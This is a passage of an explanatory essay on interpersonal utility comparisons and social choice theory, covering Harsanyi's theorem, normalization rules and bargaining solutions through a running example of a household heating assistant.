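Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that, for any number of people, adding utilities is the only impartial rule that needs just unit comparability and responds to every improvement in someone's utility. A rule is impartial if swapping people's utilities makes no difference. To see why such a rule must ration by the sum, suppose warm gives Anna 5 and Ben 1, and cool gives each of them 3, so both sums are 6. Unit comparability lets us subtract 3 from Anna's utilities and 1 from Ben's without changing the ranking. Warm then gives her 2 and him 0, while cool gives her 0 and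 him 2, so an impartial rule must rank them equally. If cool were slightly better for Ben, with nothing else changed, it would have the higher sum and the rule should rank it above warm.

Level comparability leaves more choice. Gevers and Kevin Roberts found that a rule may rank outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person, the best-off person or the person at any fixed position in between. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describe a weak equity condition that requires at least one case where narrowing the gap between two people does not make things worse. Of these rules, it excludes only the one based on the best-off person. With two residents, the only remaining rule gives priority to the worse off, but in a larger household the assistant could still base its decisions on the second-best-off person.

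A common extension, leximin, compares the next worst off whenever the worst off do equally well under two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a zero point that means the same for everyone would also be enough to escape Arrow's theorem, even if units and other levels could not be compared.

Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even when levels and units of utility are fully comparable across people, the available rules must ignore a range of concerns about distribution. Suppose we give extra weight to people with low utility by adding the square roots of utilities. If the warm setting gives Anna 16 and Ben 0, and a timer gives each of them 5, the square roots add up to 4 for warm and about 4.47 for the timer. If we add 100 to every utility, the totals become about 20.77 and 20.49, which reverses the order. This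 rule therefore needs a meaningful zero as well as comparable units and levels.

These rules also ignore everything except utilities. Blackorby and Bossert explain that this follows from universal domain, independence and the condition that two options are equally good if each person has the same utility under both. If Ben pays the whole bill, or Anna promised last week that he could choose the temperature, that matters under these rules only through its effect on their utilities.

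### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi reached the sum in 1955 without assuming that the utilities of different people are comparable. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his result for a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries. Each person's ranking of the lotteries must satisfy the conditions for expected utility. The group's ranking must satisfy them too. Finally, if everyone finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, the group must agree, and if someone also strictly prefers A, the group must strictly prefer it. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is that the group's utility function is then a weighted sum,

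V = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + … + c,

where uᵢ is the utility function of person i, every weight wᵢ is positive, and c is a constant that affects no decision.

The proof relies mainly on lotteries. Suppose the warm setting is worth 1 to Anna and 0 to Ben, the cool setting is worth 0 to Anna and 1 to Ben, and the timer is worth 0.5 to each. If the assistant tosses a coin between warm and cool, each of them has an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and the timer. The assistant must be indifferent too, so V(timer) = ½·V(warm) + ½·V(cool). The same reasoning with other lotteries shows that an outcome's value rises linearly with each person's utility.

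People who care about equality may reject this step, because the timer gives both residents something, while the coin toss always leaves one with nothing. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality in itself has a reason to reject the Pareto condition when it applies to lotteries. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the condition that the group itself should maximise expected utility. If warm and cool are equally good for the group, that condition makes tossing a coin no better than choosing warm, although only the coin gives Ben a chance.

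The theorem does not conflict with Sen's result because it concerns one fixed set of preferences, and so imposes no independence condition connecting what the group prefers in different situations. It shows that some weights represent the group's preferences once those are given, but it gives no method for finding weights for a household that has no joint preferences yet.

### Why the weights remain open

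Suppose the warm setting is worth 1 to Anna and 0 to Ben, while the cool setting is worth 0 to Anna and 0.6 to Ben. If each person has a weight of 1, warm scores 1 and cool scores 0.6, so the assistant chooses warm. Now multiply Anna's utilities by 10 and divide her weight by 10. Warm still scores 0.1 × 10 = 1, and every other outcome and lottery also keeps its score. Only the product of Anna's weight and her utilities affects the decision, so a weight of 0.1 doesn't mean that she counts for less than Ben.

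With the original utilities but Ben's weight raised to 2, cool scores 1.2 and the assistant now chooses it. The assistants with the old and new weights both maximise expected utility, and both agree with the residents whenever the residents agree with each other. They satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises but run the house differently. The theorem doesn't determine the exchange rate between Anna's and Ben's utilities, which is as open as the rate between the warmth and thrift hypotheses was.

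Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991) describes Harsanyi's results as supporting "weighted utilitarian" rules, and Greaves accepts that they do not support a stronger conclusion. Some later versions add an impartiality condition to make the weights equal. But to apply that condition, we have to know what it would mean for Anna and Ben to swap utilities, which requires a common scale.

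An assistant that satisfies the theorem's three premises has weights, which together with the utilities imply a rate at which it trades Anna's gains for Ben's. Designers who hope to stay neutral can decline to choose this rate, but then something else will set it, such as the scale on which the utilities happened to be stored.

### Whether the sum is a sum of well-being

Even with the right weights, the theorem might not support utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of people's well-being. The utilities in the theorem describe preferences between lotteries and may not measure how well a person's life goes. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection". Sen raised it in the 1970s, and Weymark later stated it formally.

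Suppose the well-being of both residents is measured on a common scale from 0 to 1, and each person's utility is the square root of their well-being because they are cautious about risk. The lukewarm setting gives each of them a utility of 0.7, which corresponds to a well-being of 0.49. If the warm setting gives Anna a well-being of 1 and Ben 0, it has the higher total well-being, 1 to 0.98. But the utilities add up to 1 for warm and 1.4 for lukewarm, so an assistant that maximises the sum of utilities would choose lukewarm, even though a utilitarian would choose warm.

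Harsanyi replied that if we always choose policies by a weighted sum of these utilities, refusing to call them welfare only disguises that we are utilitarians. This reply assumes that the utilities measure welfare, which Sen questioned. Sen thought that we could judge by introspection how much better one situation is for a person than another, regardless of how she would choose between lotteries.

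Greaves agrees that Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but she thinks he may have been right not to accept it. In her view, the meaning of "twice as large a gain in well-being" was probably never settled. She compares it to asking whether a cubic package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer depends on whether "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume, and the phrase has no fixed meaning in ordinary usage. If talk of well-being was equally indefinite before decision theory, Harsanyi was free to make it precise by using utilities from lotteries. Physicists did something similar with "mass" after relativity showed that the old word could refer to two different quantities.

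This defence works only if well-being did not already have a definite scale. If it did, and that scale differed from the scale of these utilities, as in the square-root example, Harsanyi's premises would imply that adding up well-being is wrong. Greaves concludes only tentatively that well-being had no definite scale.

Others have looked for support in the theory of measurement. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse and concedes that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. But he still does not accept that it gives the utilities the moral significance Harsanyi needs.

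Fleurbaey and Mongin remark that utilitarians had made little effort to answer Sen, and they add assumptions to Harsanyi's theorem so that its conclusion can have a utilitarian meaning. Mongin (1994) had already proved a version that covers many possible sets of preferences at once, which he thought answered at least one of Sen's main objections. Replies of this kind show what a utilitarian has to assume beyond Harsanyi's premises, although a critic can reject these extra assumptions.

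If the heating assistant's job is to satisfy the residents' preferences, it can use the utilities it has learned without resolving this dispute, though it still needs the weights. If its job is to make their lives go as well as possible, it needs the weights and also needs to know how much their choices between lotteries reflect caution about risk.

### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's lotteries have known probabilities, so nobody disagrees about how likely each outcome is. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the theorem does not hold when people have different beliefs as well as different utilities, as when Anna thinks there is a 90% chance of frost tonight and Ben thinks the chance is 10%.

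A plan that affects only Anna might raise her utility by 1 if there is a frost and lower it by x if there isn't. Her expected gain is 0.9 − 0.1x, so she favours the plan if x is less than 9 and opposes it if x is more than 9. Ben is indifferent, so the assistant must side with Anna for every value of x. It can do this only if it also gives frost a probability of 0.9. By the same argument, it must give frost a probability of 0.1 to side with Ben on plans that affect only him. No assistant with a single set of beliefs and fixed positive weights can do both.

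Even if we weaken the Pareto condition so that it applies only when both residents strictly prefer a plan, an assistant that maximises expected utility can generally meet it only by taking its beliefs from one resident and giving the other a weight of zero.

It is doubtful whether the assistant should defer to people's agreement when they agree only because their beliefs differ. Suppose Anna is 90% sure there will be a frost, and Ben is 90% sure there won't. They agree that he will pay this month's bill if there is a frost and she will pay it otherwise. Avoiding the bill is worth 1 to each of them, and paying it is worth −1, so each expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and wants the deal. But one will lose exactly what the other gains, so with equal weights their utilities add up to zero whatever the weather.

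Greaves reports an argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont that people are entitled to their own tastes, but that their beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference. On this view, the Pareto condition should apply only to lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. The assistant can then still use a weighted sum of the residents' utilities, combined with its own weather forecast. The alternative is to keep the full condition and let the weights change with events. Andrew Critch has shown that this shifts priority over time towards whoever predicted better.

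To use its own forecast, the assistant must separate what Anna and Ben want from what they believe, and it cannot do this from their behaviour alone.

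## Rules for putting utility functions on one scale

Harsanyi's theorem leaves open how much weight each person's utilities should get. Economists and philosophers have proposed rules that set the weights using only each person's preferences. Such a rule gives the same result if we multiply Anna's utilities by ten or add a constant to Ben's, so it doesn't matter which scale the assistant used to store them.

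We can compare the rules on a single case. The assistant can heat the whole house, heat one room or leave the heating off. Anna's utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, because for her heating one room is exactly halfway between the other two options. Ben's are 0, 0 and 1, because he only wants to avoid the flat fee the supplier charges for any evening the heating runs.

### From worst to best

The simplest rule gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adds. It replaces u by

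v(x) = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

Anna's and Ben's utilities already have this form. Heating the whole house scores 1 + 0 = 1, heating one room scores 0.5, and leaving the heating off scores 0 + 1 = 1, so the first and last options tie. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that Arrow credited the idea in 1951 to Abraham Kaplan, apparently based on a conversation. Economists now call the rule relative utilitarianism.

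*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives the 0-to-1 rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. One of those conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, prevents a rule from using other options to judge how strongly each person prefers one setting to another. Dhillon and Mertens therefore dropped the part of it that stops the group's ranking from depending on the strength of people's preferences. The 0-to-1 rule is the only one that meets the remaining conditions.

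Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They ask how much a planner would lower one person's chance of getting their best option rather than their worst, in order to raise another person's chance slightly. They assume that this exchange rate depends only on those two people's preferences, that it doesn't change when people change their minds about a redundant option (one that everybody considers equivalent to some lottery over the others), and that the planner treats everyone symmetrically. The rate must then be 1, as in the 0-to-1 rule. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it doesn't cover Anna and Ben. Börgers and Choo offer these conditions as a possible description of how planners choose, and don't defend them as ethical principles.

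### Equal variance

The 0-to-1 rule sets a person's scale by their best and worst options and ignores how the others are spread between them. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, illustrate the problem with moral theories in place of people. A woman gives 99% probability to a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. On a 0-to-1 scale, a lie is as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first. Under this rule, she should therefore refuse to lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. The second theory puts every option at either 0 or 1, so the choice of whether to lie spans its whole range, while ordinary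 choices span only a tiny part of the utilitarian range.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose giving everyone the same variance, which measures how widely a person's utilities are spread around their average m:

σ² = Σ p(x) · (u(x) − m)².

Here p(x) is the weight of option x, and the weights add up to 1. Dividing each utility function by its standard deviation σ makes every variance equal to 1. If the three heating settings have equal weight, σ is 0.408 for Anna and 0.471 for Ben. Heating the whole house then scores 1/0.408 = 2.45 and leaving the heating off scores 1/0.471 = 2.12, so the assistant heats the house. Ben's utilities all lie at one extreme or the other, so their standard deviation is larger than Anna's over the same range, and dividing by it leaves him with a smaller range than hers.

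One argument for scaling utility functions to equal variance is that it gives everyone an "equal say". With n options, a utility function is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. A function that assigns every option the same number has no influence on the decision, so we can measure a person's say by the distance from their utility function to the nearest such point. For ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation. But if we define distance as the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports the 0-to-1 rule.

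Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also borrow the idea of voting power. Suppose we give one person slightly more weight without knowing what everybody else wants. To make the chance that this changes the decision the same for everyone, we have to equalise the average difference between two options. To make the benefit that each person expects from the change the same, we have to equalise variance. They find the second version more natural and tentatively conclude that equal variance is the best rule of this type.

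The heating case shows how much depends on the choice. The scores below count each person's worst option as 0.

| What the rule makes equal | Whole house | One room | No heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 2.45 | 1.22 | 2.12 |
| Average difference between two options | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Best minus average | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average minus worst | 2 | 1 | 3 |

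Sen mentioned a version of the last rule, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned the one above it, to show that the 0-to-1 rule is arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both because turning a person's utility function upside down changes that person's scale. Armstrong nevertheless finds "best minus average" the most appealing, since an agent's job is to improve on random behaviour. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, he adds that an agent completely ignorant of its own utility function would give up this much utility to discover it.

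### Options that nobody would choose

Suppose the heating is either on or off. Anna's utility is 1 for on and 0 for off, and Ben's is 0 for on and 1 for off, so the two settings tie. Then the assistant discovers a third option, running the heating all night with every window open. Anna would be as cold as with the heating off, so this option is worth 0 to her. It is worth −9 to Ben because of the bill.

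Neither Anna nor Ben would choose to open the windows, but with that option included, Ben's utilities now run from −9 to 1. The 0-to-1 rule turns them into 0.9 for heating on, 1 for heating off and 0 for open windows. Heating on therefore scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 in total, and heating off scores 1. The difference between on and off still counts as 1 for Anna but only 0.1 for Ben, so his dislike of an option that was never going to be chosen makes him lose.

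Equal variance has the same problem if all three options have equal weight, since the difference between on and off then counts as 2.12 for Anna and 0.22 for Ben. Unequal weights can partly fix this. If the open windows have a weight of one in 10,000 and the other two options share the rest equally, the differences are 2.00 and 1.96. The 0-to-1 rule treats every option alike, however far-fetched, so the designers would have to remove the open windows from the list.

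When options are weighted equally, the equal-variance result can depend on how finely they are divided, a problem Armstrong describes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. In the example with the three original settings, the assistant might list "heat the whole house" four times, once for each colour of the control panel light. If it gives all six entries equal weight, equal variance now favours no heating, by 2.68 to 2.62. The 0-to-1 rule is unaffected, because copies of an option never change anyone's best or worst. Armstrong, who worked on these rules with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, considers this sensitivity a big worry, because an agent can always divide the world more finely by details that nobody cares about. He reports that they found no rule clearly superior to the others, and that the 0-to-1 rule, which he calls the dumbest, has surprisingly good formal properties.

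The designers also have to decide whether to rescale for each decision separately. If the only question is whether to set the thermostat to 20 or 20.5 degrees, the 0-to-1 rule stretches Anna's faint preference to a full unit, the same as Ben's strong one. With only two options, every rule in the table reduces to a majority vote in this way, and a series of such votes can form a cycle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to set each scale once, across all the decisions that might arise. They take the weights from the decision-maker's beliefs before any experience, so that the scale doesn't shift as she learns. They admit that this is much harder to apply, but in their view it defines the right choice and need not be a procedure that anyone can follow.

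A large enough set of options may have no best or worst option. If every larger bill is worse for Ben and there is no largest bill, the 0-to-1 rule cannot set his scale. The equal-variance rule sometimes can. For example, if a bill of n hundred pounds has a utility of −n and a weight of 1/2ⁿ, the variance of his utility is 2. But if the utility is −2ⁿ, his average utility is infinitely negative, so the variance is undefined and the equal-variance rule fails too.

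### Multiplying gains

John Nash's bargaining rule doesn't add utilities at all. It selects the option with the highest value of

(u₁(x) − d₁) · (u₂(x) − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the utilities of the fallback, which is what happens if the two people cannot agree. Both must do at least as well as the fallback. Doubling Anna's utilities doubles the product for every option, and adding a constant to them changes nothing, so the ranking doesn't depend on her scale.

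Suppose the fallback is worth 0 to both Anna and Ben. Each of the three settings leaves at least one of them with no gain, so the product of their gains is always 0. But if the assistant heats the whole house with probability p and otherwise leaves the heating off, the product is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is ½. The rule therefore selects an even lottery between heating the whole house and leaving the heating off. This violates Harsanyi's premise that the group maximises expected utility, because such a group never ranks a lottery above both of its prizes. Anyone who agrees with Diamond that tossing a coin is fairer will see this as an advantage of the rule.

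Nash derived the rule of maximizing the product of two people's gains in 1950 from four conditions. No available option may be better for both people than the selected one, rescaling either person's utilities must not change the result, a symmetric situation must have a symmetric result, and removing options that were not selected must not change the result. The second condition lets us rescale the utilities so that the option with the highest product gives each person a gain of 1. No available option can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of it with the highest-product option would give a higher product. If every pair of gains adding up to at most 2 were available, the first three conditions would select a gain of 1 each. By the fourth condition, removing the pairs that aren't actually available doesn't change that result.

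Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different solution from a different set of four conditions. In their solution, each person gets the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Anna and Ben could each gain at most 1, so each gets 0.5 from the same even lottery.

The two solutions differ when one person could gain more than the other. *Comparing Utilities* (Demski, 2020), a post that explains these rules to alignment researchers, gives an example. In an everyday version of it, Anna and Ben have £2 to divide, and each values money in proportion to the amount. Both solutions give them £1 each. If Anna can receive at most £1, Nash's solution is still £1 each, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives her 67p and Ben £1.33, because the most he could receive is twice the most she could. This breaks Nash's fourth condition, because the limit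 on Anna's share removed only divisions that had not been selected, yet the selection changed.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution has a different advantage, monotonicity. If new options leave Anna's maximum unchanged and let Ben get at least as much as before at every level of utility for Anna, he never ends up worse off. Nash's rule doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier bargaining example, it replaced an agreement worth 0.75 to each person with a new one worth 1 to one person and 0.7 to the other. If either person could already get 1 while the other got nothing, Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution would instead raise both to about 0.77. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends their approach to larger groups, where it becomes leximin applied to rescaled utilities.

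### Choosing the fallback

None of the three heating settings is worth 0 to both residents, so a fallback worth 0 to both would have to be something else, such as a broken boiler on an evening when the supplier still charges the fee. A more natural fallback changes the result. If the heating stays off unless both agree to turn it on, it stays off, because Ben already has what he wants and cannot gain from a change. If the fallback is one heated room, which is worth 0.5 to Anna and 0 to Ben, the assistant heats the whole house with probability 0.75.

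Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, extended the product rule from bargaining to ranking outcomes for a society. They replaced the fallback with an "origin", a state that is among the worst for everyone. Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objected that a barely perceptible improvement for someone very badly off can then outweigh enormous changes for others. If Ben is 0.001 above the origin, raising him to 0.002 doubles the product, which would justify almost halving Anna's gain.

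Demski's main worry is that bargaining rules reward threats. Suppose Anna threatens to run the heating all night with the windows open unless they reach an agreement. The fallback is now worth 0 to her and −9 to Ben. If the heating is on with probability p and off otherwise, the product of their gains is p(10 − p), which is highest when p is 1. Her threat changes the outcome from an even lottery to the heating being on for certain. We could define the fallback to exclude threats, but Demski expects people to respond by misrepresenting their preferences, or even changing them, to get a better fallback.

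Demski still sees an advantage in the bargaining rules. Suppose Anna and Ben divide £2 and each can receive all of it. Every rule that adds rescaled utilities gives a pound the same weight for both, so it ranks £2 for Anna and nothing for Ben as highly as £1 each. The product is highest only when they divide the money equally. He leaves open whether any method combines the strengths of both approaches.

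### Incentives to misreport

People may gain by misleading the assistant when it has to learn their utilities from what they say or do. Suppose Ben now values one room at 1, the whole house at 0.3 and no heating at 0. Under the 0-to-1 rule, one room scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the whole house scores 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. If Anna pretends that one room is as bad for her as no heating, the score for one room drops to 1 and she gets the whole house.

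Demski believes that the best strategy under this rule is to choose a threshold, then report 1 for everything above it and 0 for everything below. If people can't lie, they have a reason to become someone who actually has such all-or-nothing preferences. He suggests that political outrage may be an example.

Under equal variance, such exaggeration gains Anna influence over one comparison but loses her influence over another. If she reports honestly, the difference between the whole house and one room counts as 1.22, and the difference between the whole house and no heating counts as 2.45. If she exaggerates, both count as 2.12. The lie still works in this example because she knows that no heating has no chance of winning.

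If she knew nothing about what others wanted, any two settings might be nearly tied. Her chance of changing which one won would be roughly proportional to the difference she reported between them, and her benefit would be the difference she really felt. If we multiply chance by benefit and add over all pairs, the exaggerated report is worth only 87% as much to her as the honest one. By this measure, no report with the same variance does better than the truth. Demski says that equal variance removes the incentive to lie if everyone agrees about how probable the outcomes are, and he asks whether some variant could handle disagreement. Armstrong notes that any rule of this general kind sometimes rewards lying, unless it makes one person a dictator. After the voting theorist Jameson Quinn warned about equal variance, Demski came to think that the 0-to-1 rule was probably better in practice.

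### Equal scales and equal respect

Giving everyone's utilities the same range or variance seems to treat people as equals. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) makes this explicit by adding an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's premises. If only two people care which of two lotteries the group chooses, and their opposing preferences are equally strong, the group must be indifferent. This makes all the weights equal and leads to the 0-to-1 rule. But Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference on the 0-to-1 scale, so the condition already contains most of the conclusion. They acknowledge that using this measure is a normative judgement. It treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not. Like Robbins, they base this assumption on ethics, not evidence.

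Suppose Anna has a circulation disorder that makes cold evenings painful, while Ben would hardly notice the fee. Their preferences among the three settings, and among lotteries over them, could be the same as before. A rule that uses only these preferences must treat this household the same as one in which Anna is a little chilly and Ben is desperate for money. If equal respect requires the same concern for the same amount of suffering, no such rule can guarantee equal respect.

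Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three possible purposes for a common scale. It might show how people's utilities really compare, though the example makes it hard to believe that it does. It might set the true comparison aside for fairness, so that someone with enormously strong preferences cannot dominate everyone else. Or there might be no true comparison, and the scale would help people reach an equitable agreement. They consider the objection that we can be unfair to a person but not to a moral theory. They disagree among themselves about whether an equal say is relevant to how theories really compare, but think it clearly matters for the other two purposes.

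Equal scales can penalise kindness even when they are used to share influence. Suppose Anna gives equal weight to her own comfort and to Ben's utility. Her utilities become 0.5 for heating the whole house, 0.25 for one room and 0.5 for no heating, which rescale to 1, 0 and 1. Adding Ben's gives 1, 0 and 2. No heating originally tied with heating the whole house, but now it wins because Ben's preferences count in Anna's utility as well as his own. Demski thinks altruists shouldn't lose out like this and considers counting only the part of each person's preferences that concerns themselves. One reply is that Anna gets more of what she wants when Ben is satisfied, so ignoring this would fail to respect her preferences.

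### Why no rule is canonical

A timer worth 0.9 to both Anna and Ben would win under the 0-to-1 rule, under equal variance with equal weights, and, if the fallback were worth 0 to each, under both bargaining solutions, so the designers would not have to choose between these rules. Without such a compromise they do have to choose, and no rule is canonical. Each of the main rules follows from conditions that a reasonable person could accept, but the conditions conflict, and the preferences don't determine which condition to give up.

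Mathematicians have proved that some of these conflicts are unavoidable. Rachmilevitch writes in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that, among efficient and symmetric solutions that don't depend on anyone's scale, only Nash's stays the same when unselected options are removed, and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's is monotonic. No such solution therefore has both properties. Börgers and Choo cite Graciela Chichilnisky's theorem about rules that turn individual preferences over lotteries into a group preference. No such rule can treat people symmetrically, respect unanimous preferences and prevent small changes in individual preferences from ever causing a jump in the group's preference.

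More data about Anna and Ben would not settle which rule to use. Two assistants could know both residents' preferences over every lottery and still act differently. One might use equal variance and heat the house, while the other might use Nash's rule and toss a coin. They would disagree only about what to equalise between the residents.

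## Possible grounds for comparing people's utilities

Anna's and Ben's preferences don't settle what to equalise between them, but other evidence might. We could imagine living as each of them, measure how they feel, count the changes they can detect, or find out what they would pay. Each approach needs a premise connecting its evidence to how much is at stake for each person.

### Imagining being someone else

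In the 1950s Harsanyi proposed comparing people by asking what an impartial observer would choose. The observer has an equal chance of becoming Anna or Ben, and would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If he maximises expected utility, he ranks each heating setting x by

½·V(Anna, x) + ½·V(Ben, x),

where V(Anna, x) is his utility for being Anna when the house has setting x. Since he would have her tastes, V(Anna, x) must rank the settings as she does.

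Suppose an observer has an equal chance of being Anna or Ben. He assigns a utility of 1 to being Anna in a warm house and 0.2 to being Anna in a cool one. For being Ben, he assigns 0.6 in a warm house and 0.9 in a cool one. The warm house averages 0.8 and the cool one 0.55, so he chooses the warm house. Economists call his preferences between different people's lives "extended preferences". They put Anna's and Ben's utilities on the same scale, so Anna's gain of 0.8 from warmth can be compared with Ben's loss of 0.3.

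Another observer could respect the residents' preferences just as well, but give being Anna 0.7 under the alternative and 0.5 under cool, and being Ben 0 under the alternative and 0.9 under cool. Cool then wins, with an average of 0.7 against 0.35. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2017) find that combining different people's extended preferences runs into a problem related to Arrow's theorem, and they recommend giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives to avoid it. The problem would disappear if all observers had the same extended preferences, and Harsanyi argued that they must.

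His argument starts from the causes of preferences, such as upbringing, health and age. Anyone exposed to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences, so the same function describes how causes produce preferences in everybody. If we include all these causes in the description of a life, that function seems to give a ranking of lives that everyone shares.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows what goes wrong with a simpler case. Suppose your preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on your age t, and the function

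U = (t/100)·log c + (1 − t/100)·log e

represents them. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U rises from 3.85 at age 40 to 3.93 at age 60. This doesn't mean that you would like to be older. Dividing U by t/100 leaves your preferences at every age unchanged, but the new function falls from 9.63 to 6.55 between the same two ages. Either function gives a separate ranking of comfort and excitement for each age, and neither contains any information about how you rank the ages themselves.

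Harsanyi's universal function likewise gives one ranking of lives for each set of causes, not one ranking for everybody. An observer's upbringing shapes his preferences even about lives with a different upbringing. Broome prefers being an academic, with an academic's tastes and pay, to being a financial adviser, with an adviser's tastes and pay, because he values contributing to knowledge. He knows he wouldn't value it as an adviser, and he expects an adviser to have the opposite preference.

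Another argument in Harsanyi's presentation is that an observer who took on all of Ben's characteristics would keep nothing of himself. Being Ben would then be exactly as good for the observer as it is for Ben, and this value is the same for every observer. If people always prefer what would be better for them, all observers must therefore rank the lives in the same order.

Broome accepts everything here except the assumption about preferences. Ben's evening can't be better than Anna's just because some observer prefers it. At most, rational and well-informed observers would agree, and Broome doubts even that. The academic and the adviser give different weights to knowledge and luxury, and he sees no reason to think either is mistaken. He is sure we can compare people's well-being, so he concludes that the comparisons must come from something other than preferences. In *Extended preferences*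 (1998), he treats this as a refutation of ordinalism, the view that all our information about well-being comes from preferences.

### If well-being is getting what you prefer

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He asks how we could compare Anna and Ben if how well off they are depended only on how far the world matches their preferences. If we know only their rankings, we can tell whether each person is at the top, at the bottom or in between, but not whether Anna's intermediate position is higher than Ben's. Counting the options below each position doesn't help, because we can divide options as finely as we like, and lotteries make their number infinite.

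If their preferences also have cardinal utilities with an upper and a lower limit, Hausman thinks the 0-to-1 rule is the only correct way to compare those utilities. He argues, without appealing to fairness, that when Anna and Ben are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfied, so neither can have less satisfaction than the other. Anyone who insists that Anna's worst outcome is worse than Ben's must be thinking of something other than preference satisfaction, such as pain.

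Hausman's scale covers everything a person has conceived of. Suppose Anna's present life lies 0.6 of the way from the worst life she has imagined to the best. She then reads about a life that is twice as far above the worst as her old best. Her present life drops to 0.3, so she counts as much worse off, although nothing else has changed. Hausman takes results like this as evidence that well-being is not the same as preference satisfaction, since morality needs comparisons that we can accept.

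In a critical note also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub argues that Hausman fails to show that the 0-to-1 rule is the only option. She also challenges the premise that a conception of well-being is untenable if it doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons, because that premise could undermine other plausible conceptions too. If Hausman is right, an assistant built only to satisfy preferences must use the 0-to-1 rule, even when a cold evening hurts Anna far more than the bill bothers Ben.

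### Comparisons we already make

Davidson (2004, *Problems of Rationality*) thinks we already compare people when we work out what they want. To understand why Ben turns down the thermostat, we have to attribute to him beliefs and desires that make sense of his behaviour, and we can only judge what makes sense by our own standards. We might assume, for example, that he feels the cold and wouldn't spend a freezing night to save a penny. This places him in our own scheme of values, where we also place Anna. Davidson denies that this makes the comparison merely subjective, because we have no idea of what desires are like apart from the best interpretation of them.

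*Transcendental Arguments and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* argues that the original argument is open to several objections, including one that the philosopher Barry Stroud made in 1968 to arguments of this kind. An assumption could be false even if we can't understand people without it. The paper argues that a weaker version still counts against scepticism. Davidson himself didn't expect his conclusion to decide difficult cases. Ben's behaviour makes sense whether the bill matters to him half as much as warmth matters to Anna or twice as much.

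*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) separates two sceptical claims. A comparison is underdetermined if rival answers fit all the evidence. It is indeterminate if there is also no fact about which answer is right. The economist Stanley Jevons thought that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that we could never discover this if the difference applied equally to everything the two people felt.

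List considers whether much richer evidence would help. Suppose a brain scanner gives a reading that always rises with the size of a person's gain in utility. If equal gains produce equal readings in everyone, then the readings, together with people's choices between lotteries, fix a common unit. But we could multiply Ben's utilities by ten and assume that his brain converts utility into readings at a tenth of the previous rate. He would make the same choices and produce the same readings. So we can't use the scanner to find out whether everybody's brain converts utility in the same way.

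Harsanyi considered it bad science to assume a hidden difference between people who behave alike. A sceptic can answer that we have no scientific reason to assume either that there is a difference or that there isn't. List compares this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's problem about translation. When another English speaker says "rabbit", everything she does is consistent with her meaning "undetached rabbit part", but we still adopt the simpler translation. In the same way, we could assume for simplicity that equal readings mean equal utilities. Alternatively, we could decide on moral grounds that going from severe deprivation to having plenty is the same gain for everyone. List concludes that comparisons are possible, and need not be arbitrary, even if the evidence doesn't determine them.

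But a convention about utility, unlike one about "rabbit", can harm someone, since it may determine whether Anna spends the evening in a cold house. If it leaves her worse off, she can reasonably ask for a better justification than simplicity. Simplicity is also less persuasive when people visibly differ. If Anna has a circulation disorder, we have some reason to doubt that equal readings mean the same for her as for Ben.

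### Pleasure, noticeable differences and money

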